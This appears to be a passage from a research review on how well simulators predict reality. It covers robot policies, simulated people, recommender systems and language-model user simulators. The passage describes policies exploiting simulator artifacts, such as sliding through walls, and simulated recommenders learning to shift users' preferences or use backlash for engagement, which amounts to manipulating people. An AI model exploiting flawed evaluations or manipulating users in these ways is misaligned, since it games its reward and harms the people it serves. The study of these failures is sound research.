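Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

A value near 1 means policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality, while a value near 0 means the simulated scores don't predict real performance. The coefficient for success rates was 0.18 with the competition's settings. All but one of the policies reached the goal almost every time in simulation, while their success on the robot varied widely.

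Part of the explanation was an artifact of the Habitat simulator, in which a robot that hit a wall slid along it. The real robot stopped whenever it touched a wall. Many simulators and video games allow sliding because it makes movement smoother for human players. The policies had learned to steer into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat measured the straight line between the start and end of each slide, even where that line passed through the wall, so some routes counted as shorter than the shortest possible route.

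Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no noise. The competition had already run without noise, so the improvement came entirely from turning sliding off.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
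| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Path efficiency is a score from 0 to 1 that counts failures as zero and penalizes detours. One policy, trained with sliding on, scored 0.80 in the original simulator, 0.64 in the simulator with sliding off, and 0.61 on the robot.

The corrected figures are probably somewhat inflated by the optimizer's curse, because Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same room on which they report the result. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.18 to 0.844, particularly when the flaw behind it is easy to understand. The noise result is a separate warning. A simulator without noise predicted the robot's performance better than one with a published model of the robot's noise, probably because that model did not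 match the conditions in the laboratory.

The correlation can also be high when the simulator greatly exaggerates effects. If a simulator doubled the effect of every policy, the correlation coefficient would be exactly 1. The coefficient covers only the policies compared, so a new policy trained against the corrected simulator might exploit a different flaw.

This remedy assumes that researchers can run a varied set of policies, including bad ones, on the real system. Later work suggests that this is worth the effort. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between performance on a standard simulated benchmark and performance on real robots across four tasks, so systems that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on real robots. With simulations built to match the real conditions closely, the correlation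 was 0.895.

### Current practice

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, review what roboticists do now. Their general recipe is to design a simulation that represents everything relevant to the task, make it as accurate as is practical, and choose training methods that can cope with the remaining errors. Developers then train the policy, test it on the real system, adjust the simulator in light of the results, and train again. Besides randomization, the review covers these remedies:

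| Remedy | How it works | What it needs from the real system |
|---|---|---|
| System identification | Tune settings such as friction and delay until the simulator behaves like the robot | Recordings of the robot, often new ones after each round of training |
| Learned correction | Train a model to correct the simulator's predictions | Recordings to compare with what the simulator predicted |
| Reconstruction | Build the simulated surroundings from images of the real ones | Images or scans of the place where the robot will work |
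| Mixed training data | Train on real and simulated experience together | Recordings of real robots at work |
| Adversarial training | Train a second policy to disturb the first | Nothing during training |
| Restricted movement | Keep the robot slow, so that modeling errors matter less | Enough knowledge to say which movements are safe to simulate |

When testing on the real robot would be too dangerous or expensive, Aljalbout and colleagues suggest measuring "offline replay error". Researchers feed the actions from a recording of a real robot into the simulator, then average the distance between the simulated and recorded states over time. This needs only existing data, but it checks the simulator only on the actions in the recording. A policy trained later may take other actions, and the simulator's errors on those could be large even if the replay error is small.

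Errors in a simulator, like errors in a reward model, matter most around the behavior the optimizer settles on. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which a model accurate mainly around high-scoring behavior led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. Making a simulator more accurate overall is therefore not always the best use of effort.

Many newer simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a robot's camera will show next. These "world models" have artifacts of their own. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested several on 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, using a conventional simulator as the ground truth. The existing models tended to show the robot completing its task even after it had failed to grasp the object. A line fitted to their results implies that a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time.

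The main test of a world model is still whether its results correlate with those from real robots. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for example, checks whether policies rank in the same order in both. *WorldFailBench* (2026) argues that matching success rates don't show that a model reproduces how a policy fails, so it also compares the kinds of failure and the stage at which they happen. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends letting a policy try to exploit the model, because optimization can reveal errors that passive checks miss. Someone also has to check what the simulator counts as a success. *Physical AI* describes a part that gets a full score for reaching the right depth in a simulated socket but would not stay in a real one.

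Some robot simulators also contain simulated people. Aljalbout and colleagues list them among the sources of the reality gap because they are usually simple agents that move in fixed patterns and react to the robot in basic ways. The researchers warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave.

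## Why simulated people are harder to check than simulated machines

Programmers could make the simulated people in robot simulators less crude, but those people would still be harder to check than a simulated leg, because physics constrains legs much more tightly than psychology constrains people. People also change their behavior when they realize what a system is optimizing for.

### What researchers cannot observe or repeat

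Robot simulators use the equations of mechanics. A programmer may enter the wrong friction or leave out a mechanism, but the equations still rule out most impossible movements. Psychologists have no agreed equations for human behavior. Nothing in a language model prevents a simulated customer from staying with the gym just because the chatbot wrote that the customer would stay, and a subtler artifact may look like an ordinary decision. An optimizer therefore has more ways to produce false alarms.

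People also differ from one another more than robots of the same model do. Suppose 2% of the gym's customers are vulnerable to a message, which raises the share of them who stay from 50% to 90% and has no effect on anyone else. The overall share rises by only 0.8 percentage points. To tell that rise from chance, the gym would need about 31,000 customers who got the message and as many who did not. A simulator that left out the vulnerable customers would match the average almost perfectly, so checking it against the average would give false reassurance.

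In the Habitat experiment, each policy could drive the same route three times because earlier runs didn't change the robot. But a customer who has fallen for the ten-minute discount remembers it. The gym can't return her to her earlier state and try guilt instead, so it has to compare large groups of different people. If a strategy might do serious harm, researchers shouldn't test it on people even once. A false alarm about such a strategy is therefore hard to refute, and false reassurance may last until a real product hurts someone.

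Researchers can measure where a robot's foot went with a motion-capture system, but they have to infer what a customer wants or believes from her choices and answers. One customer may stay because the chatbot reminded her that she enjoys swimming, and another because she felt too embarrassed to refuse. A simulator could predict both choices correctly and still get the reasons wrong. Researchers using it might then mistake rational persuasion for manipulation, or the reverse.

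### When the records show only mild influence

Ordinary customer-service records contain few threats or elaborate lies, so a user model fitted to them has little evidence about these tactics, which are the ones that matter most. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, studied a similar problem in human-robot interaction, using a simulated self-driving car.

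The car starts ahead of a human driver on a three-lane road, and two trucks block the middle and right lanes. It can let the driver pass, or it can merge into the left lane in front of the driver. Merging earns more reward but requires the driver to make room, so the car has to discover that it can influence the driver.

Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of modeling the driver. A structured model represents the driver as balancing a few aims, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, with weights estimated from observed driving. A black-box model is a neural network that predicts the driver's movements without assuming any aims. Both started with records of the driver alone on the road.

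The car could plan from the start to merge in front when it used the structured model, because a driver who wants to avoid collisions will slow down, but it waited when it used the black-box model. More records didn't help, because they showed a robot car driving at constant speed near the driver, which influenced the driver only mildly. Letting the car collect its own data didn't help either, because it never cut in and so its data never showed the driver making room. The black-box model improved only when the researchers added examples from the best possible policy, and it then needed about ten times as much data as the structured one.

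In a study of manipulation, the car's waiting would be falsely reassuring, because there was an effective way to influence the driver that appeared in neither the records nor the car's own experience.

Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver in ways that contradicted the structured model. One version had blind spots, one planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot car. The structured model still tended to produce better driving, particularly when the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on an altered one.

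Some of this was luck. The car cut in because the structured model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down. Cutting in brought a higher reward over the whole drive, but the planner looked only a few steps ahead, where a correct prediction would have made it seem like a bad choice. A strategy's success therefore doesn't prove that the model behind it was right. A structured model could also cause a false alarm if its designer assumed that drivers yield and real ones don't. All the drivers in this study were programs, so the results don't show how often either kind of model would fail with people.

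### People who catch on

Real drivers might stop yielding after several self-driving cars had cut in front of them. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this kind of reaction the basis of a famous critique of the statistical models used to compare economic policies. He wrote such a model as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x contains the government's actions and other outside influences, and ε is random. The numbers in θ, which economists estimate from past data, describe how people respond. To compare policies, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. But people's responses depend on their expectations, which a new policy changes. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that the government follows. Estimates from data collected under one rule may not describe how people will respond under another.

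One of his examples concerns inflation. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise can't immediately tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. She produces a little more in case it is demand. In simplified form,

extra output = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people expect 2% inflation and get 5%. Output rises by 3k, and past data will show a dependable link between inflation and output. If the government then keeps inflation at 5%, people come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

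The gym's false discount could lose its effect in the same way. Early records might correctly show that a ten-minute deadline persuades customers to stay. Once customers learn that the offer always comes back, the deadline stops working, but a simulator fitted to the early records would still predict a large effect.

A fixed model can also understate an effect. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that lasts one year on average and then disappears for five. Firms hurry to invest before it expires. In his simplified calculation, the credit had about 4.5 times the effect that economists would predict if they treated it as permanent.

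Lucas accepted that the economic models of his time made good short-term forecasts, partly because people usually adjust slowly. But he argued that good forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. He thought economists could hope to predict how people respond to rules they know and understand, but he saw no way to predict how they respond to policies that deliberately fool them. Manipulation tends to fall into the second group because it often depends on concealment.

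Lucas's consumers change their plans, but people can also change their understanding of who they are, as the philosopher Ian Hacking described in *Kinds of People* (2006). In what he called the looping effect, experts classify people, the classification changes them, and the experts then have to revise the classification.

Hacking's example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people showed the expected symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and this became part of the standard description. Clinics, conferences and television talk shows helped to spread the idea, so the label wasn't the only cause. People may also resist a classification, as the gay pride movement did.

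A researcher might ask a language model to play a lonely user who depends on a chatbot. As doctors and journalists discuss such users, some may recognize themselves and become wary, while others may start to see their dependence as normal. A simulator built on older descriptions could then overstate the risk to the wary users and understate it for the others. Hacking doubted that any two cases would follow the same course. *Capricious Kinds* (2020) points out that classification can also feed back on things other than people, and says the difficulty lies in predicting what will change and what will stay the same.

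### How predictable are people?

Machines are not always easy to simulate either. Slipping feet spoiled many of the walking gaits that Mouret and colleagues optimized in simulation. Roboticists commonly vary friction and other quantities at random during training, according to *AgentRobustBench* (2026). Much human choice is also regular enough to predict.

The most ambitious evidence for this is Centaur, a model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). They made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on participants it had not seen, its average score corresponded to giving each person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. It also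 predicted choices in experiments with a new cover story, an additional option or an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with a game that has two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that nearly always predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, because players seldom switch. When the model plays the game on its own, it will keep choosing the same machine even after the odds swap.

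Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted choices in this game better than the original Llama did, but when it had to continue from its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. User simulators always continue from their own earlier replies, because each reply becomes part of the conversation.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play a different slot-machine game by itself. It earned about as many points as people did and explored a similar amount. Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not adjust its exploration to the number of rounds left. The two teams used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. A model can match people on average and still miss how their behavior depends on the situation.

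Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the experiments' instructions with an order to always choose option J. If Centaur had followed the order, its predictions would have become useless, but it still predicted people's original choices better than the specialized models in all four tasks tested. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies partly on statistical patterns in the responses, although it did best with the correct instructions. A user simulator that does the same might react too little to what a chatbot tells it, which could falsely reassure people testing the chatbot.

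Other critics say Centaur lacks human limits. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, mentions that it recalls excessively long strings of digits and has superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model behaves implausibly because nothing in it imposes the basic constraints of human cognition.

An imperfect simulator can still be useful. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, 2026) used Centaur to look for theories of how people choose between two products. In each of 25 cycles, an automated system designed experiments, collected Centaur's choices and rewrote whichever of two theories fitted those choices worse. The researchers then tested the final theories on ten experiments with real people. The best had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for the better of the two classic theories the system started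 from. Theories developed from the people's own data did only slightly better, at 0.018.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that this worked because they needed Centaur only to show which theory was better. They also kept the search to plausible theories, and the experiments stayed close to Centaur's training data. They advise switching to human participants when experiments move away from that data or when competing theories make similar predictions.

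Searching for ways to manipulate a simulated user is likely to produce situations unlike those in its training data. Centaur's data come mostly from experiments on learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues still hope to add more social psychology, along with information about participants' age, personality and social background. Their results are good evidence that a model can predict ordinary choices, but weak evidence that it can predict how a vulnerable person responds to pressure.

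### Which robotic remedies carry over

Random variation protects against false alarms with simulated machines, and it also works well with simulated people. The gym could train its chatbot on several language models with varied instructions, so that a line that works on only one of them earns little reward. Testing on other user models also helps. Phan and colleagues tested agents on nine other user models. Agents trained with MIMESIS, their learned user simulator, scored higher on all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, with an average of 29.5 compared with 26.1. But none of the nine was a person, and language models trained on similar text may share a flaw.

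Randomization favors policies that work across most trials. It can therefore eliminate a tactic that works on one customer in fifty, along with tactics that exploit artifacts, unless the policy learns to recognize those customers. Researchers studying manipulation should include vulnerable customers deliberately and report the effects on them separately. The simulated customers also have to reveal what real ones would, because a policy can't learn to exploit details it never sees. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that UserLM, when playing job applicants, left out the past clients and coworkers that real applicants mention.

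Matching the simulator's noise to reality mostly fails with people. An engineer can repeat a sensor reading a thousand times and measure how much it varies, but a customer who hears the same question twice may answer differently because she has heard it before. Much of the variation between customers also reflects real differences, which random noise would not reproduce.

Jakobi's minimal simulations depend on expert knowledge of the real system. Psychologists may know enough to build one for a narrow, well-studied choice, but not for an open-ended conversation.

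Testing a few messages on real people is still valuable, but it takes many more trials than testing a robot. To estimate one message's effect with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the gym would need about 200 customers who receive it and 200 who do not. Testing ten messages against one comparison group would take about 2,200 customers, whereas Mouret and colleagues needed about ten runs of one robot. The gym could also ethically test only fairly harmless messages. A high correlation between their simulated and real effects would not show that the simulator predicts the effects of harmful messages accurately, just as the black-box model did not learn about strong influence on the driver from mild influence.

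Researchers can also do the equivalent of replaying recordings by giving a user model a real conversation and having it predict the person's next reply. They should do this, but they should also let the model produce whole conversations by itself and compare those with real ones, because Centaur's weaknesses appeared mainly when it ran alone.

Tuning the simulator to new recordings works for people too, but the results go out of date sooner. Customers may trust a chatbot less after it has misled them or their friends, whereas the floor a robot walks on doesn't change because the robot has a new gait. After each major change in the chatbot's strategy, the gym would have to wait long enough for customers to adjust to it, then collect new data.

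## Recommender systems: simulated viewers, scripted accounts and real audiences

In 2021 and 2022, researchers warned, based on simulations, that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning could change people's preferences to make them easier to please. Others have since tested recommendation feeds on thousands of people. Their results help show which warnings were mistaken, but no experiment has reproduced the simulations' conditions with real users.

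### Two ways to profit from changing a user

Carroll and colleagues represented each simulated user's preference and each item as directions on a circle, with engagement highest when the two match. The users drift toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, an idea adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. Their choices are also more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others. Near 270°, a user is about 55 times as likely to pick a perfectly matching item as an equally common item at right angles to it, compared with only 2.7 times near 80°. Predictable users pick items they like more often, so they produce more engagement.

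The users started near 130°. When they saw random items, they drifted loosely toward 80°, but a policy trained to maximize long-run engagement moved them to around 270°, where engagement was higher. Carroll and colleagues scored each policy's recommendations by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

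| Policy | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next step's engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes the sum of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run policy did best with the users it had changed, but those users would have gained nothing from its choices if they had kept their original tastes. This result depends on two assumptions about users. If the feed could not change their preferences, the policy would have nothing to exploit, and if they were equally predictable everywhere, it would have no incentive to push them toward 270°. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the policy would act on its incentive.

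They also trained a policy on a user model fitted to records of the simulated users' choices. The fitted model scored this policy at +1.48 by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, but its true score was −1.83. The model missed much of the harm, although it still correctly ranked the policy below one trained to avoid such shifts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans instead assumed a backlash, in which each opposing article multiplies a user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor p that averages more than 1. The policy spent roughly the first quarter of its 30 recommendations identifying the user's side. It then showed mostly opposing articles until about halfway, and articles from the user's own side after that. It treated new kinds of partisan user the same way. Centrists have no opposing side in this model, and the policy recommended what they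 already liked.

The simulation's rules determine how strong the backlash must be for this to pay. A strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles earn an average of 12 clicks. Replacing the first with a right-wing article earns

0.1 + 29 × 0.4p

which is more than 12 only if p is above about 1.026. If p is 1.1, the best plan is to show seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones, for about 18 clicks.

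A crude rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source performed about as well as the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the harmful policy when a much less harmful one performed nearly as well.

The two simulations make opposite assumptions about how people respond to political content. To push a user further left, a recommender would show left-wing content in Carroll's simulation and right-wing content in Kasirzadeh and Evans's. A policy trained in either simulation would backfire in the other, so at least one of these tactics must fail on any given real person.

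### Customers built from records

Shi and colleagues built Virtual Taobao, a shopping simulator whose customers are modeled on recorded behavior instead of an assumed rule. They collected about 400 million records by running a random search policy on part of the real site. They then fitted the customer model together with a model of the search engine, because a customer model fitted to one fixed engine might respond unrealistically to a new one.

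Even so, extrapolation error meant that a powerful training algorithm could produce a policy that did well on the simulated customers and badly on real ones. Shi and colleagues wanted to keep the new policy close to the one that had produced the records, but a company often has no usable copy of its old policy. They noticed, however, that most of the recorded actions were small. An action here is a list of numbers that controls how the engine ranks products, and its size, or norm, is written ‖a‖. They reduced the reward r for unusually large actions:

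r′ = r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

With the paper's settings, ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action of size 0.01 or less keeps its full reward, and an action of size 1.01 keeps half. On the real site, policies trained with this penalty consistently led to more sales than policies trained without it. The penalty keeps policies only roughly near the data, since a small action can still be an unusual combination of numbers.

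Shi and colleagues also tested the penalized policy, trained entirely on simulated customers, against two conventional models fitted directly to past purchases. Real customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages the policy produced, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the conventional models, and the policy raised revenue by more than 2%.

This success provides little evidence about manipulation. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes Virtual Taobao because the policy's actions don't affect the user's behavior in the next round. When a simulated customer buys something or leaves, the program draws a new one, so a policy can't gain anything by changing a customer's tastes. A researcher who searched Virtual Taobao for preference shifts would find none and might be falsely reassured. The penalty on large actions would add to the problem, because it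 discourages strategies unlike those in the records, including any that would manipulate real customers.

### Accounts that click by rule

Researchers outside a company usually can't inspect or retrain its recommender, so many have written programs that open YouTube accounts, play videos and record what the site recommends next. Such a program is a very simple user simulator. The simplest versions always click either the top recommendation or one chosen at random.

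YouTube trained its recommender on real people, so the recommender has not learned to exploit these scripted accounts. But researchers may mistake the account's path for a person's. A scripted account that reaches an extremist video after 20 clicks shows that the path exists, but a real viewer might have lost interest after two. Scripted accounts can also miss paths that people do take. *Systematic review*, an article on YouTube and problematic content, found that most audits ignored personalization, so their accounts saw recommendations that weren't tailored to any viewer. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that audits without real users' activity data may overlook or underestimate routes to harmful videos.

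Some researchers give each account a political viewing history before recording its recommendations. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 accounts, 60 for each of six political groups, all registered as men between 30 and 40, and found a left-leaning bias. An earlier audit, in which real people followed a clicking rule in their own accounts, found a center-right bias. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that scripted accounts received more Republican-aligned content. The audits differ in their dates, methods and measures of political slant, so their results don't necessarily contradict one another. None of them shows how much the recommender changes what a person watches.

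### Separating the recommender from the viewer

To measure that change, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without following recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this comparison with real viewing histories. A research company had recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans, from which they chose 125 histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 93 came from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are so rare that a random sample would have included only one or two.

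For each history, four accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a fixed rule. One took the top recommendation beside the video, one took a random recommendation from beside the video, and one took a random recommendation from the homepage. If the rule-following accounts had ended up with more partisan videos than the person chose, the recommender would have been pushing toward extremes.

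On average, they ended up with less partisan videos. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. It was also larger for people who had just watched several far-right videos in a row. Such bursts often precede more far-right viewing. This result suggests that the person's interests have changed, since the recommender does not respond to a burst by recommending more far-right videos. A smaller experiment on far-left viewers gave similar results.

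Hosseinmardi and colleagues also switched accounts with a far-right viewing history to centrist videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar recommendations after roughly 30 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage 90 videos later.

The experiments took place in early 2023 and can't be repeated on YouTube as it was in 2018, before the company changed its algorithm in 2019. YouTube said the change cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

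The method has a deeper limit for studying manipulation, because it counts everything in a person's real history as that person's own preference. If years of recommendations had already made someone more extreme, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the account replaying that person's history would watch extreme videos and the recommender would look moderate by comparison. Researchers can use scripted accounts to measure what a recommender offers, but they need real people to measure its effect on beliefs, because scripted accounts have no opinions to change.

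### Changing the feed for real people

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. A "slanted" feed offered three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the other side, while a "balanced" feed offered two of each. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and right after it, and the researchers combined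 the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted feed had almost no detectable effect on opinions, although the experiments could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions were two groups in one minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives with the slanted feed ended up 0.03 more conservative than those with the balanced feed, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. The feed had no consistent effect on trust in the media or hostility toward the other party.

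These results are weaker evidence of safety than the sample size suggests, because the two feeds led people to watch fairly similar videos. The slanted feed raised the share of like-minded videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of an extra like-minded video per liberal and half of one per conservative. In addition, a participant who picked the one opposing video got a feed slanted the other way from then on.

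The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment. Participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Increasing extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did end up with somewhat different opinions depending on whether their sequence was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect it.

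Liu and colleagues do not rule out that recommenders radicalize some people. Their feeds were not personalized, and they avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccines for ethical reasons. They also say they could not have detected effects of months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Were the warnings false alarms?

The popular claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers toward extremism appears to be wrong, at least for the years since 2019. Counterfactual bots and experiments on people both provide evidence against it, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

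These experiments also give little support to the backlash that Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed. Liberals and conservatives with Liu's balanced feed saw more opposing videos than those with the slanted feed, but did not become more extreme. In the one experiment with a significant difference, they ended up slightly less extreme. The experiments measured opinions rather than clicks, and the exposure was brief, so they don't rule out a backlash elsewhere.

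No study has yet tested the more general warning that a recommender will learn to change its users if doing so increases its reward. Liu's feeds followed a fixed rule and did not adapt to the participants, and Hosseinmardi's accounts were scripted, so the recommender could not influence their views.

Whether small effects add up over years depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each session moves a person by e, and a fraction d of the accumulated shift survives until the next session. The total approaches

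e / (1 − d)

If each session had an effect of 0.01, too small for Liu and colleagues to detect, and half of the accumulated effect faded between sessions, the total would level off at 0.02. If only 5% faded, it would grow to 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. The experiments don't show which rate of fading is closer to the truth. Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, says in Pavlak's *Research Record* (2025) that long-term estimates might require further assumptions about how persuasion decays.

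A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not change party allegiance or hostility toward the other party. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political opinions.

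Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had a lasting effect through the accounts people followed. It led new users of the algorithmic feed to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may instead differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, an experiment that begins after years of exposure may find no effect because most of it has already happened. That could apply to earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram, and perhaps to Liu's participants.

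Political slant may also be the wrong thing to vary. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that changing the ideological mix of a feed often has little effect, whereas an experiment on X that changed how much partisan hostility people saw had a measurable short-term effect.

Harm to small groups remains the hardest to detect. About 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube, according to Paul in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, so harm to one user in a thousand would affect nearly 250,000 people. None of these experiments could have detected an effect that rare.

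The results from X show that a feed can change opinions, which makes the reassuring reading of short experiments less convincing. They don't confirm the simulations, since they don't show that the feed's algorithm learned to change opinions because changed users were more profitable. To test that, researchers would have to spend months comparing a recommender trained for long-run engagement with one trained only for the next click, and measure opinions separately from clicks. They would probably need a platform's cooperation, because outsiders can usually randomize only the settings a site already offers.

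## Language-model users and the agents trained against them

Simulated customers are easier to check than simulated viewers of a recommendation feed, because a person can take the simulator's place in the same conversation with the same chatbot. Researchers made several such comparisons in 2026. Some studied only how simulated users behave, while others trained agents against simulated users and then tested the agents on a different simulator or on people.

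### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. Each task describes an airline or shop customer with a request, such as a refund for an air purifier, and gives the agent a database and a set of company rules. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

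They summarized the comparison in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these compare habits, such as how often customers are polite or how many words they write. If a habit has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two values match. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of about 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. For the sixth, the language model and the human customer both rated the agent after the same conversations, and the score falls as their ratings diverge.

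The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, with an index of 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.7.

| Score | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, variety | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much detail customers give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubts, questions, objections | 74.5 | 88.0 |
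| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Opinions of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **Average of the six** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the gap. People kept their messages to three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. When the agent asked one human customer for a name and ZIP code, he typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and later thanked the agent for its help. The human conversation took eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o's.

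Simulated customers also pushed back less. In one airline task, a person who got the wrong booking twice replied "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized and suggested something else for the agent to do. Across all its messages, GPT-4o changed its request more than twice as often as people did. The simulators were also too generous when they rated the agent afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

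These differences made the agent's job easier. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. With four models fine-tuned to simulate people or play characters, however, it succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, and get frustrated after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did and showed even less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

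The index is a limited guide to manipulation. It detects many habits by matching words, and its score for reactions to errors counts frustration anywhere in the conversation, not only right after the agent makes a mistake. It also compares averages, which hide small groups of vulnerable customers.

### Training against one predictable customer

Zhou and colleagues did not train an agent on their simulated customers, so their inflated success rates came from customers who were easy to serve, not from an agent learning to exploit them. *LOGIGEN*, by contrast, trained a language model to do customer service by reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing every customer. The agent was rewarded for leaving the database in the correct state, not for pleasing the customer. The customer's replies still mattered, because a customer who volunteers a useful detail makes the task easier.

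The experiment compared two sampling temperatures for the simulated customer. A language model gives each possible next word a probability p, and at temperature T it picks words in proportion to

p^(1/T)

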